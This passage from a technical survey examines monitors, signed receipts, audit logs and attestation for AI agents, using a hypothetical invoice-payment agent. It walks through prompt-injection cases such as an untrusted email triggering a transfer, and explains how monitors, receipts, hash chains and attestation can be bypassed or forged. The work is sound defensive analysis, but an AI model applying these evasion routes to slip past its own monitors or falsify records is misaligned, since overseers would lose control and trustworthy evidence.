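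ARM, the proxy from *Causality Laundering*, improves tamper resistance and keeps the visibility of the tool layer. It intercepts calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools on separate servers. ARM receives each tool's name, arguments and results, and records which results later calls used. It assigns each item of data a trust level τ and gives a call v the lowest level of anything that contributed to it:

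MinTrust(v) = min { τ(u) : u is data that v depends on, directly or indirectly }

For example, an untrusted email asks for a $50,000 transfer. The agent passes the request through a formatting tool and then tries to send the result to the finance department. The result looks like it came from an approved tool, but ARM traces it back to the email and blocks the message. ARM can also assign different trust levels to fields in the same record, such as a trusted name and an untrusted email address. Someone has to set those levels correctly, and ARM needs accurate information about which data each call used.

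The evidence for ARM is thin so far. ARM blocked three attacks that a simpler version missed and made each decision in under a millisecond, but the attacks were built by hand to demonstrate features that the simpler version lacked. *Causality Laundering* reports no false-alarm rate and no trials in which a leading model chose the tool calls.

ARM cannot observe anything past the tool call, so, like the in-process filter, it cannot follow a program started through `run_python`. A system-level monitor can intercept the program's effects, but it has to infer what they mean. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that run shell commands, infers that meaning from system calls.

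| Design | What it intercepts | What it cannot determine directly |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | MCP tool calls, with their arguments and results | What a program does once a tool has started it |
| Sovereign Execution Broker | Requests to change cloud resources, each with a certificate | Whether the approved change was a good idea |
| OpenShell | File access, system calls and outgoing connections | The amount of a payment, unless middleware reads the request body |
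| *Kairos* | File operations and network requests that leave a virtual machine | Which tool call or purpose an effect belongs to |
| Tether | The system calls and network requests of each shell command | Whether a program's output contains the data that it read |

The company can combine a check that has good visibility with one that is hard to tamper with. A filter in the harness could examine the conversation and refuse a payment that a hidden instruction seems to have caused, while the broker enforces the limit and the list of suppliers. If the plugin disables the filter, the broker still enforces both.

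### Ambiguous commands

Shell commands are hard to judge in advance because the same text can have different effects. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site. It then copies a confidential list of servers over the report and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the first is acceptable.

Tether runs each command before deciding whether to accept its effects. The command works on a copy-on-write layer, so changes go to a temporary copy and the real files stay as they were. A proxy holds any network request. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into a few abstract actions, such as copying a file or uploading it. It then applies its policy to those actions, and either commits the changes and forwards the request, or discards everything.

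The policy depends on labels that move with the data. When the agent copies the server list over the report, the report takes on the list's label, "sensitive". The rule against uploading sensitive files then blocks the second upload, and would do so even if the agent had passed the list through several temporary files.

System calls show which files a program read and wrote but not what it did with the data. Tether therefore assumes that anything a program read may be in anything it writes afterwards. This cautious assumption causes some false alarms. Searching all files with `grep -r`, for instance, opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

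Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and used Lean to prove seven properties of their test policy, including that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs cover sequences of abstract actions but not the translation from system calls into those actions, which the researchers checked with randomly generated tests and with attacks by a language model. Those checks found gaps, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. In the first round, 40% of the model's attacks succeeded, and after two rounds of repairs none did.

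The researchers tested the whole system by replaying recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's automatic monitor, which uses a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line alone does not show what a script does.

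Tether's perfect score needs some qualification. The researchers refined their policy by running drafts on benchmark sessions, which probably improved the result. The sessions were also recorded, so the agent couldn't try something else after a refusal. The 344 sessions exclude attacks that used databases or background processes, because Tether can only block those tools entirely. They also exclude attacks where the harm is in what the content means. For example, if an agent is allowed to edit a source file and writes malicious code there, every system call is legitimate.

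*Kairos* handles ambiguity by delaying the decision. Suppose an agent is setting up a software project, and an online guide tells it to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. The hook may be useful or malicious. *Kairos* stores the new file in a temporary layer and lets the agent continue. If the hook later tries to send a private key to a stranger, the monitor refuses the request, and a separate language model that reviews the held changes can discard the hook.

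The monitor can also hold a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply. If it held a payment from the invoice agent, the agent would continue as though the payment had succeeded. *Kairos* approves or refuses the held payment before it lets another request that changes something leave the machine, so an email telling the supplier about the payment could not go out first. If the monitor refuses the payment, it has to tell the agent, because it cannot erase the stand-in reply from the model's context.

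*Kairos* distinguishes confinement, the guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, from authorization, the choice of which effects to release. Confinement holds even for a fully hostile agent if there are no unmonitored channels, the host machine works correctly and the model's provider does not help the attacker. Authorization is weaker because the monitor judges where a value came from by comparing it with values the agent has read, and an agent can defeat that comparison by encoding a secret.

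On AgentDojo, *Kairos* reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the monitor. A version that refused everything the policy could not approve completed only 42.7%, so delaying actions instead of refusing them mainly helps the agent complete ordinary tasks. But AgentDojo simulates its tools. *Kairos* used an adapter that passed named tool calls to the monitor, and its policy specified which argument gave the destination. The result supports the decision method, but it doesn't show how well the method works with the raw file operations and web requests that a deployed monitor would receive.

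### Changes between check and use

If something changes between the check and the action, the system can do something the check did not approve. The payment broker avoids the simplest version of this problem as the earlier wrapper does, by using the same value it checked to make the payment. If a broker instead checked the message and forwarded it for another program to parse, it could approve $400 and the payment could be for a different sum, because the two programs might parse the message differently.

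A stage in OpenShell's middleware can replace the body of a request. The company should compare the amount with the limit in the last stage that can replace the body, because otherwise a later stage could change the amount after it was approved.

Programs can also behave differently on each run, so a monitor that tests a script and then runs it again for real has checked only the first run. Tether instead commits the changes it observed, without running the command again.

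Changes in the outside world are harder to control. A firewall change may be safe when the admission service approves it and dangerous an hour later. He and Yu have the broker compare the relevant parts of the approved state E with those of the current state S just before it acts:

distance(project(E), project(S)) ≤ ε

The `project` function keeps only what matters for the proposed change, and ε is the difference that the policy tolerates. With ε at zero, even a new firewall description caused a refusal, and the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload for this reason. The comparison shortens the dangerous interval but doesn't eliminate it, because the cloud may return an outdated state or the state may change right after the query. To eliminate it, the target must compare and change the state in a single step, as the payment broker's database does when it updates the daily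 total.

Revocation has a similar delay. The broker checks for cancelled certificates every five seconds, and in tests it took up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing them. A temporary credential the broker has already issued can stay valid for much longer, up to 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud.

### Denials that leak information

A refusal can leak information. In the main example of *Causality Laundering*, an agent follows hidden instructions to read a protected password file. The monitor blocks the attempt, but the wording of the refusal reveals that the file exists. The agent then emails that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that only tracks data from successful reads would not block it. By repeating such attempts, an attacker could learn which files or records the system protects.

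ARM records each denied call and treats the next call as possibly influenced by the denial. In the example, it blocks the email. This rule is crude, because it also blocks a harmless call that comes next and misses an attacker who waits for one more call. As the paper presents the algorithm, a single denial could even stop an agent completely, because each blocked call counts as a new denial and makes the following call suspect too. A practical version would need a way to end this chain.

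Less about the payment broker needs to stay secret, but its refusals can still reveal information. If it returned "unknown supplier" for some requests and "over the limit" for others, an attacker who controlled the model could learn which suppliers the company pays. The code above therefore returns the same word for every refusal, and the company can log the reason where only its staff can read it.

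Vague refusals can keep the agent from finishing the user's task. *Kairos* tells the agent which action it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands, and the researchers credit this message with recovering some of the tasks that attacks would otherwise have derailed. For the invoice agent, a reasonable compromise is to explain refusals that depend only on the request, such as those for an excessive amount, and give no reason for those that depend on confidential records. An agent that knows the limit might split an invoice into smaller payments, but the daily total and the one-payment-per-invoice rule restrict this.

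### Kernel faults and control of the machine

If the broker and the agent share a machine, both depend on its kernel. If the agent's code exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel, it can also read the broker's memory, including the payment key. Sistla and colleagues exclude such attacks from Tether's guarantees. OpenShell reduces the risk by blocking many of the system calls that an attacker might use to reach a flaw, but it still has to allow the calls the agent needs.

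The virtual machine in *Kairos* has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host, where the monitor runs. But *Kairos* leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine and controls only the network route. If a key leaked, the attacker could use it from any other computer.

For payments, the simplest protection is to run the broker on a separate machine. An attacker who controls the agent's kernel could then send requests to the broker, as the currency plugin can, but could not read the broker's key. The broker's own code and network interface would still have to withstand attack.

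A separate machine can also help in case 4, depending on who controls it. If the operator runs both machines, it can change the broker as easily as the harness. If the customer runs the broker and has never given the operator the key, a dishonest operator, like a compromised harness, can request payments within the limits but cannot exceed them. The customer then no longer has to rely on the operator's promise that the $500 rule is in force.

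## What a signed verdict proves

A customer cannot always run the broker. If the company buys the invoice agent as a service and the operator keeps the provider's key, the company has to rely on records of what the agent did. In several recent designs, the filter or verifier records the tool call and its decision after each check, signs the record digitally and stores it as a receipt. The signature is for someone who reads the verdict later, on another machine. The harness may not need it. In the External Verifier Contract, for instance, the harness reads each verdict directly from a process it started.

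### What verification establishes

A signature scheme uses a private key sk for signing and a public key pk for checking. Signing a message m with sk produces a signature s. Anyone with pk can compute Verify(pk, m, s), which is 1 if s is valid for m and 0 otherwise. The scheme is unforgeable if nobody without sk can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on other messages of their choice. Therefore

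Verify(pk, m, s) = 1  ⟹  a holder of sk signed m.

Suppose m is this receipt:

```
{"tool": "send_payment", "to": "Acme Ltd", "amount": 400,
 "decision": "allow", "time": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z"}
```

If someone changes 400 to 4000 in the stored copy of a receipt, the signature no longer verifies. An employee who can edit the log but doesn't have the key therefore cannot alter a receipt unnoticed.

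A "holder" is anyone or anything able to use the private key, including the filter, a plugin in the same process, an administrator or a thief. The reader also needs to get the public key, pk, from a source they trust. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a public key embedded in a receipt doesn't show who is authorised to sign, since an attacker could create a new key pair, sign a false receipt and embed the matching public key. The signer also writes the time in the receipt, so a thief with the private key can backdate receipts.

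### The code and policy behind a verdict

A valid signature does not prove that the intended filter code produced the verdict. If the signing key is in the harness's memory, the currency plugin can copy it and sign an "allow" verdict for a $4,000 payment that the filter never approved. Even without an attack, if a developer deploys an old build with a limit of $5,000, that build will approve the payment and sign the verdict as usual.

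Zhou's CATP, which adds signed receipts to Claude Code and Codex, deals with part of this problem. When it makes a decision, it logs a hash of the policy it used. The receipt copies this hash from the log instead of computing a new one from the current policy file, so a later change to the limit doesn't affect the receipt. An auditor who has the policy file can check it against the hash. The hash identifies the policy but not the program that applied it, so a modified program could log the hash of the $500 policy while enforcing a different limit. Zhou therefore counts the CATP program, the operating system and the custody of the key as trusted.

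Some receipts do not identify the verification policy. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a software pipeline that one person built and operates. A verifier outside the agent's sandbox runs checks on the agent's code and signs a receipt that covers the repository, the task, the starting commit, and hashes of the code and the environment. The fields Hua lists do not identify the set of checks, the policy, or the version of the verifier. In tests, the pipeline rejected receipts that were altered, expired, or paired with different code or a different environment.

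Hua's receipts are valid for at most an hour. If the invoice company used similar ones and lowered its limit from $5,000 to $500 at noon, a receipt from 11:40 that allowed a $4,000 payment could still pass at 12:30. Hua treats the missing fields as an open question, not an observed weakness, and the expiry time limits how long an outdated receipt can be used. The broker described by He and Yu avoids the problem by rejecting certificates that don't carry the current policy version.

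Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies what a system for checking agents' actions must do. An AARM receipt must contain:

- the tool, operation, parameters and time
- the session and its accumulated context
- the identities and privileges involved
- the decision, the policy that matched and the reason
- any human approval or delay
- the outcome
- a signature that others can verify offline

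The list doesn't require a version or hash of the policy, or anything that identifies the code that evaluated it. If the company changed the limit in a policy called `payment-limit` but kept the name, receipts from before and after the change could refer to the policy identically.

### The action behind a verdict

The verdict may also be for a different action from the one the harness dispatched. A compromised harness can get the signed "allow" for $400 shown above from an intact verifier and then pay Acme $4,000. The receipt is genuine, so an auditor who has only the receipt will wrongly conclude that the agent obeyed the rule. A bug could have the same effect, for example if the harness sent the verifier the deposit amount on an invoice and then paid the full total.

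The payment broker closes this gap by making the payment from the same values it checked. A system that checks and pays separately has to compare the two afterwards, and Zhou's experiments show how easily an implementation can omit that comparison, even within its own records.

A CATP receipt copies several fields from a log entry, and the reader also receives an export of the log to check the receipt against. Zhou used a temporary key to sign one correct receipt and to prepare 12 faulty combinations of receipt and log. The original verification program accepted five of the faulty ones, in which the receipt's decision, tool, time, reason or matched rule differed from the log. These five had valid signatures because Zhou held the key, but a valid signature does not show that a receipt matches the log, and the program had not compared those fields. Once Zhou added the missing comparisons, the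 program rejected all 12 and accepted the correct receipt.

Another gap can arise before signing. Claude Code and Codex describe tool calls in different formats, so CATP uses an adapter for each to convert calls to a common form. The Codex adapter joins a command's arguments with spaces. Zhou gave it two commands, one that prints the single argument `a b` and one that prints the two arguments `a` and `b`. Run directly, they print "a b" and "ab", but the adapter turned both into the same text, so CATP computed the same hash for both.

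Zhou used artificial inputs and did not demonstrate an attack on Codex. Still, checking a receipt later cannot recover a distinction that the adapter discarded. If an adapter for the invoice agent dropped the currency, receipts for 400 dollars and 400 euros would be identical apart from their timestamps.

### Whether the harness obeyed

A signed refusal does not prove that the action didn't happen. The verifier might sign a refusal for a $4,000 payment, and the plugin might then make the payment anyway with the provider's key. The log would then look like good evidence that the control worked. A signed "allow" doesn't prove that a payment was made either, because the connection to the provider might have failed.

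On an honest machine, CATP's hook saves the decision to disk before it gives the harness permission to act, and refuses the action if it cannot save the record. This adds a median of about 85 milliseconds to each call. Zhou tested whether the harnesses follow these decisions, using real copies of Claude Code and Codex with a script in place of the model. The eight tests covered allowed and refused shell commands and file writes in both programs. No refused action left a file behind, and every allowed action ran. These results are evidence about the two versions tested, but a CATP receipt from another machine doesn't establish that the harness there behaves the same way.

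The reliability of AARM's required outcome field depends on where the information comes from. In one of Errico's architectures, a gateway forwards each call to the tool and receives the response, so it can record the response directly. In another, a software vendor runs the agent and asks the customer's policy service for decisions. Errico acknowledges that these customers have to trust the vendor to implement the hooks correctly and not bypass them. If a dishonest vendor reports "not executed" after making a payment, the customer's service will sign a false outcome.

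*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) addresses a related ambiguity in the word "approved". Each record has a label showing whether the approval could have stopped the action, whether another system enforced it, whether the action ran without a firm approval step, or whether the recording system only learned about the action afterwards. If the labels are accurate, they prevent readers from mistaking a report made after the action for a working control.

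Wang also has a category called "non-execution proof" for blocked or abandoned actions. The name is too strong, because such a record can establish that the system marked the $4,000 payment as blocked but cannot rule out that another program made the payment by another route.

### Actions without a record

Receipts also cannot prove that every action was submitted for a verdict. If the plugin calls the payment function directly, the filter receives no request and signs nothing. The company could then hold 199 valid receipts for 200 payments, and the receipts would not show that one is missing.

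In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that links a change in a company's software to the agent sessions that produced it. They write that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the contents, but not that the contents are true or include every relevant fact. The signature also does not prevent deletion, and a session that never reached the collecting program is missing from the record.

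Their remedy is a gate outside the agent that blocks any software change without a valid record. The gate works from the change itself, so it can detect that the whole record is missing. But it has no independent list of sessions, so it can't detect that a record lists two sessions when there were three. Kainan and Hershman present a design but report no results from a running system. The equivalent for the invoice company would be a payment provider that refuses any transfer without a receipt.

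#### Hash chains

Many audit logs link their entries in a hash chain to make tampering visible. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins its two inputs. Suppose the log contains an approved payment of $400, a refusal of $4,000 and an approved payment of $250. If someone deletes the refusal or changes its amount, the stored h₃ will no longer match the entries before it, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

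The chain covers only the entries in the log that the reader receives. If the plugin pays without calling the filter, the payment never enters the log, and the next legitimate entry links to the previous one without a gap. CATP's hook, for example, is inactive when it finds no policy file. An operator could remove the file, let the agent pay $4,000 and put the file back, and the chain would still be intact.

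If the operator deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain, so checking the chain won't reveal the deletion either. An operator who can write to the whole log can also change an early entry and recompute every hash after it, because computing a hash requires no secret.

The usual defence is a checkpoint, a short summary of the log that someone else keeps. Zhou tested this with a log of 600 entries and checkpoints taken at entries 200 and 400:

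| Entries left in the log | Check of the chain alone | Check against the checkpoint at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 550 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 350 | Accepted | Detected |

The checkpoint revealed the larger cut because 350 entries cannot reproduce a summary of 400. It could not reveal the loss of the last 50 entries because they were added after it. CATP prepares checkpoints of under 200 bytes but doesn't publish them, so each user must have someone outside the machine keep them. If the invoice company received one every evening, the operator could secretly remove or change only entries made since the last one. But the operator could still choose not to log a payment.

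AARM recommends, but does not require, a hash chain for the session's context, and it does not require receipts to be chained. Each receipt must include the context at the time of the decision, including earlier actions in the session. A later receipt may therefore record a payment whose own receipt is missing. No such trace remains if the missing receipt was the last in its session or if the operator withholds all of the session's receipts.

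#### Measuring completeness

Wang proposes a number for how complete the records of an action are. For an action a, let R_exp(a) be the stages at which the system expects a receipt and R_obs(a) the stages for which it has one. The completeness of the receipts is

ρ(a) = |R_exp(a) ∩ R_obs(a)| / |R_exp(a)|.

Wang uses four stages: before the model's input, before the tool runs, after the tool runs, and before the output. If all four receipts are expected and two are present, ρ is 0.5. Wang measured an average ρ of 0.516 over 96 test runs, which replayed 24 scenarios through four kinds of agent system. Wang attributes the low average to deliberately including systems that only import evidence after the fact. Reporting the figure is better than presenting all these systems as equally well monitored.

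The weak point is the denominator, because the formula takes the expected stages as given. If the operator's configuration sets them, the operator can raise ρ from 0.5 to 1 without new evidence by removing the two missing stages from the list. A system that expects no stages but has at least one receipt also scores 1. The ratio applies only to known actions, so a payment that the system never registered has no ratio and does not lower the average.

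For a claim about all payments, the total number of payments has to come from someone other than the operator. The company could count the payments on its own bank statement and check how many have a matching receipt. In the earlier example, it would find receipts for 199 of the 200 payments and know which payment to ask about.

### Where the signing key is kept

A signature proves that a verdict came from the verifier only if no other code can use the verifier's key. In case 1, where the model only emits tool calls, a key in the harness can be safe if `read_file` can't open the file that contains it. In case 2, a program started through `run_python` may be able to read that file because it runs under the same account. In case 3, the plugin can read the key from memory. Signatures then can't distinguish the plugin's verdicts from the filter's, and a longer key or a better algorithm wouldn't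 help.

In AARM, Errico treats the program around the model as potentially compromised and key management as trusted, but one of the permitted architectures runs AARM as a library inside that program. Errico notes that code there can bypass the library by calling tools directly. If the library also signs receipts with a key in its own memory, that code can forge them too.

Software builds raise the same question. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for provenance, in this context a record of how someone built a piece of software. A build platform runs commands that a project's developers have written and then produces the record. The platform has to assume that some of those commands are hostile, much as the harness has to allow for a hostile plugin. The specification, whose current version is 1.2 according to SLSA's *Build Environment track*, ranks platforms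 by how hard it is to forge the record:

| Build level | What the level requires of provenance | Equivalent in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists, with no requirement that it be authentic | The harness keeps an unsigned log |
| 2 | The platform generates and signs the record | The filter signs its verdicts, but the plugin can reach the key |
| 3 | The project's build steps also cannot reach the signing secrets | The verifier keeps the key under its own account |

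SLSA's *Build* also requires a level 3 platform to prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project. SignPath, which sells code signing, says it meets the level 3 rule by storing the key in its own service, where the environment that runs the build steps can't access it.

Hiding the key isn't enough if untrusted code can choose what the key signs. OpenSSH's monitor, for example, signs hashes that the unprivileged child sends it. If a verdict signer signed any text it received, the plugin could submit "allow $4,000" and get a valid receipt. The signer therefore has to evaluate the rule and then write the decision itself. SLSA version 1.0, as quoted by Legit Security, similarly requires a trusted part of the platform to generate or verify every field of the provenance.

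Hua's pipeline shows how hard the separation can be in practice. The signing key is outside the agent's sandbox, but the verifier has to run code and tests that the agent wrote, and Hua's sources do not describe what keeps those programs away from the key. The pipeline also runs the checks and publishes the results on one virtual machine under one user account, and the scheduler has an administrator's credentials. Hua rates the separation as weaker than SLSA's level 3 and reports no test in which an agent tried to reach the verifier.

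If a key leaks, the company can cancel it, but that does not show which existing receipts are genuine, because the thief may have signed and backdated some of them. Checkpoints that someone else stored before the theft can help, because they fix the contents of the log up to that point.

In case 4, the operator owns the verifier, the machine and the key, so it can issue false receipts wherever on its side it puts the verifier. Signed receipts are still of some use to the customer, because the operator cannot easily deny making a statement that carries its signature. If the operator supplies a signed log with no payment above $500 and the bank statement contains one for $4,000, the customer has written evidence of a false record. But the customer can detect the false record only by comparing the log with something the operator did not write, such as a receipt signed by the payment provider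 or a measurement of the running software signed by a security chip.

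## Establishing what actually ran

A signed verdict leaves four claims unsupported: that the intended code and policy produced it, that it covers the action the harness dispatched, that the harness obeyed it, and that the harness submitted every action for a verdict. Evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. A security chip can report which software a machine loaded, a mathematical proof can show that a program computed its answer correctly, and an outside party such as the payment provider can report which actions reached it.

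### Attestation

Remote attestation lets someone check the software on a machine they don't control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual roles. The machine being checked is the Attester, which produces Evidence about its own state. A Verifier compares the Evidence with known-good values and issues an Attestation Result, which a Relying Party uses to decide whether to trust the machine. Because this Verifier judges machines rather than tool calls, "appraiser" is a less confusing name for it.

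If the invoice company buys its agent as a service, the operator's server is the Attester and the company is the Relying Party. The company could run the appraiser itself or hire another firm. The appraiser needs an endorsement, usually from the hardware's manufacturer, that the key signing the Evidence belongs to a genuine device. It also needs reference values, which are the expected hashes of the software. These should come from someone who has reviewed the software, because a dishonest operator could supply the hash of a build with a $5,000 limit.

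Many machines store their measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a set of special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to one of these registers. It can only extend the register with a new measurement:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

PCR stands for Platform Configuration Register. As in a hash chain, each value depends on all the measurements before it. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine measures its bootloader, kernel, verifier program and policy file, with hashes m₁ to m₄:

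P₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁), P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ m₂), P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ m₃), P₄ = H(P₃ ‖ m₄)

If the operator changes the limit in the policy file from $500 to $5,000, m₄ and P₄ both change. Software that loads later can extend the register again, but it cannot feasibly find a measurement that restores the expected value.

As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the TPM does not inspect software itself, so another component has to supply the measurements. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The kernel can in turn measure an application. A modified kernel could report a false hash of the verifier, but the bootloader would already have recorded the kernel's own hash, which would not match the reference value.

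To report its registers, the TPM produces a quote, a signature over a digest of the selected registers and some data from the requester. The appraiser sends a nonce as that data:

quote = Sign(attestation key, H(register values) ‖ nonce)

The appraiser checks the signature, the digest and the nonce. Without the nonce check, the operator could save a quote, replace the verifier with a modified version and present the old quote as current. The nonce shows only that the TPM signed the quote after the appraiser chose the nonce. The measurements can be much older, so a quote from October may describe software that the machine loaded in March.

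A quote also has to be connected to the receipts it is meant to support. The verifier could do this by creating its signing key after it starts and putting a hash of the public key in the quote, next to the nonce. Receipts signed with that key would then come from the measured verifier, provided the measured system prevents other programs from using the key or requesting such a quote.

With this link in place, attestation is evidence that the intended code and policy produced a verdict. It does not show that the harness dispatched the same action the verifier checked, or that it followed the verdict, unless the measured software also makes the payment, as a credential broker does.

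### The freshness gap in Project Veraison

The appraiser can contain mistakes too. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested the open-source appraiser Project Veraison with evidence about an automated agent's action. The evidence had to cover the action's outcome as well as the machine's state, so Sokolov extended one TPM register with a hash of the outcome. Three other registers represented the firmware, bootloader and kernel.

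| Evidence submitted | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid quote with the original outcome | Accepted |
| Quote with a different outcome | Rejected |
| Quote with one altered byte, which invalidated the signature | Rejected |
| Valid quote replayed in a later session | Accepted |
| Valid quote replayed after Sokolov's fix | Rejected |

Veraison's code for this kind of evidence never compared the session's nonce with the one in the quote. Because Veraison created a new nonce for each session and repeated it in the result, it appeared to have checked that the quote was current. Sokolov's fix adds a line that extracts the nonce from the quote and a policy rule that compares the two. Sokolov read the source code and found the same omission in Veraison's other TPM scheme, while three schemes for other hardware did make the comparison. In July, a Veraison contributor proposed a change that extracts the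 nonce and adds tests for replay but leaves out the policy rule.

The TPM in this experiment was a software emulator, so the results are not evidence that a hardware chip protects its keys. The measurements of the firmware, bootloader and kernel were only hashes of labels such as "firmware-v1". Neither limitation affects the replay problem, which was in the appraiser's code.

The rejection of the changed outcome is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Sokolov had given Veraison the digest for the original outcome in advance. An appraiser for the invoice agent could not have the digest for every payment in advance, but it could calculate the expected digest from the record it receives. This would expose a record that someone altered after the quote. But if the harness paid $4,000 and recorded $400 from the start, the record would still match the quote.

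### From loading to running

Even an accurate measurement of the verifier covers only what the machine loaded. If a crafted message exploits a flaw in the verifier's parser and changes the limit in memory to $5,000, the program and policy files stay the same, and so do their hashes. In a Python harness, an imported library can also replace the filter function in memory without changing a file.

*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks that inject no new instructions. An attacker who can overwrite a program's stored return addresses can make it jump between fragments of its own code in an order its developers never intended. To detect such attacks, *C-FLAT* proposes control-flow attestation, which produces evidence of the path a program took while running.

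C-FLAT divides a program into blocks of instructions that end in a branch. Each time the program leaves a block Nᵢ, an isolated component updates a running hash:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ), starting from zero

At the end of the run, the component signs the final hash together with a challenge from the appraiser. The appraiser has already calculated the hashes of the legitimate paths from the program's control-flow graph, a map of its blocks and the permitted transitions between them. A simplified payment verifier has two such paths:

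```
parse -> compare -> approve
parse -> compare -> refuse
```

If an attack makes the program jump from `parse` straight to `approve`, the final hash matches neither path. If the attacker instead raises the limit to $5,000, a $4,000 payment follows the first path, which is legitimate for smaller payments. The appraiser can detect this only if it also has the amount and can work out that the program should have refused.

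Other attacks don't change the program's path. Replacing the supplier's account number in memory doesn't affect the comparison with the limit, so the program takes the correct path and approves a payment to the wrong account. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data.

Control-flow attestation is also hard to apply to large programs. Each extra pass through a loop changes the running hash, so C-FLAT measures loops separately to keep the number of valid hashes manageable. Its test program, a syringe-pump controller, had only about 13,000 instructions. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), reconstructing a path from a single hash becomes infeasible as the number of branches grows, so most recent systems send the appraiser the full log. A compromised device may withhold the log, so the appraiser should treat a missing one as a failure.

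The appraiser also needs an accurate graph. Constructing a complete and exact one is still a research problem, so *ENOLA* (2025), a system for microcontrollers, uses a graph that permits some transitions the program would never make. The filter and the currency plugin also share one Python interpreter, so a log of machine-code branches gives little direct information about which Python function ran. A small compiled verifier is much better suited to this kind of evidence than the whole harness.

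#### The cost of a run-time log

The log has to be out of the program's reach, or an attacker could edit it. A separate process can protect the log, but sending every branch to that process is slow. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents ARA, a system that keeps the log in the program's own process. ARA uses a new feature of Arm processors that resembles memory protection keys. It starts before the application, checks the application's machine code for instructions that could change the memory permissions, and restricts its system calls. The platform's ordinary load-time attestation covers ARA itself, so an appraiser has reason to trust the log ARA later produces.

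Joia Neto and colleagues compared ARA with a log in a separate process on eight benchmark programs. They report that ARA was 30 to 55 times faster, although their times for the database SQLite imply a factor of less than five. The Python interpreter took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with the separate process. The comparison does not include the same programs without a log, so it does not show the full slowdown from producing run-time evidence.

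No commercial device had the processor feature yet, so the researchers used an emulator and an ordinary Arm processor on which a different instruction stood in for the permission change. The prototype also supports only single-threaded applications.

These figures aren't a reason to avoid a separate verifier for tool calls, because the invoice agent needs only one verdict per payment, and a message between processes takes little time compared with a call to the model. But a control-flow log may need an entry for every branch, which can mean millions of messages.

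### Trusted execution environments

TPM attestation of an ordinary server leaves the whole operating system in the trusted computing base. An operator with root access could still change the verifier's memory after the measurement if the measured kernel allows it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the operating system from that base by having the processor run selected code in an isolated area, often called an enclave, whose memory the operating system cannot read or change. Before the enclave starts, the TEE measures its contents so that a remote party can check them.

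This is a large improvement for case 4. The customer could require the operator to run the verifier in an enclave, and the operator could then neither raise the limit in memory nor copy the signing key. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) states the assumptions behind such protection: the TEE has no design or programming errors, the hardware works correctly, and attacks through side channels or on the hardware itself are out of scope.

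An enclave also depends on the operator's system for files and network access, and often for the time. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. If the enclave enforces the company's $2,000 daily limit, the operator could supply tomorrow's date to start a new allowance early. If the enclave stores the day's total on the operator's disk, the operator could also restart the enclave with that morning's copy of the total. Encrypting and signing the copy wouldn't prevent this. The enclave needs to get the date and the total from somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as the payment provider's records.

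#### Checking an enclave while it runs

Code in an enclave can have ordinary bugs, and the initial measurement doesn't reveal an attack that exploits them. Pott and colleagues add a second enclave that watches the first using performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as completed instructions and branches taken. Whenever the watched enclave tries to communicate with the outside, a trusted monitor records the counters and blocks that enclave's shared memory. The second enclave then looks for a legitimate path through the program that would produce those counts. If there is one, the monitor unblocks the memory. Otherwise, it stops the program.

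In the invoice agent, a hijacked verifier could do anything inside the enclave, but its approval could not leave before the check. The method is designed never to reject a legitimate path. In tests on a small RISC-V computer, it worked well for short or simple stretches of code but had a low detection rate for long and complex ones. Measuring more often shortens the stretches and improves detection, but reduces speed.

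#### Physical access and attestation keys

Excluding hardware attacks matters most when the operator is the adversary, because the operator may keep the machine in its own building. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by attaching equipment to the memory bus. Someone with such a key can sign convincing evidence that software ran when it didn't. Well-written enclave code doesn't prevent this, because the forgery need not involve the enclave.

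Birkholz and colleagues describe a related precaution, in which an appraiser trusts specific devices in a secure location instead of every device from a manufacturer. The invoice company could accept evidence only from machines in the data centre of a cloud provider that it trusts not to help the operator. The company would then rely on the provider's physical security as well as on the chip.

#### Releasing the payment key

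An operator could also run two machines, one that runs the correct verifier and passes every attestation, and another that makes payments without the verifier. The first machine's attestation quote would still be accurate.

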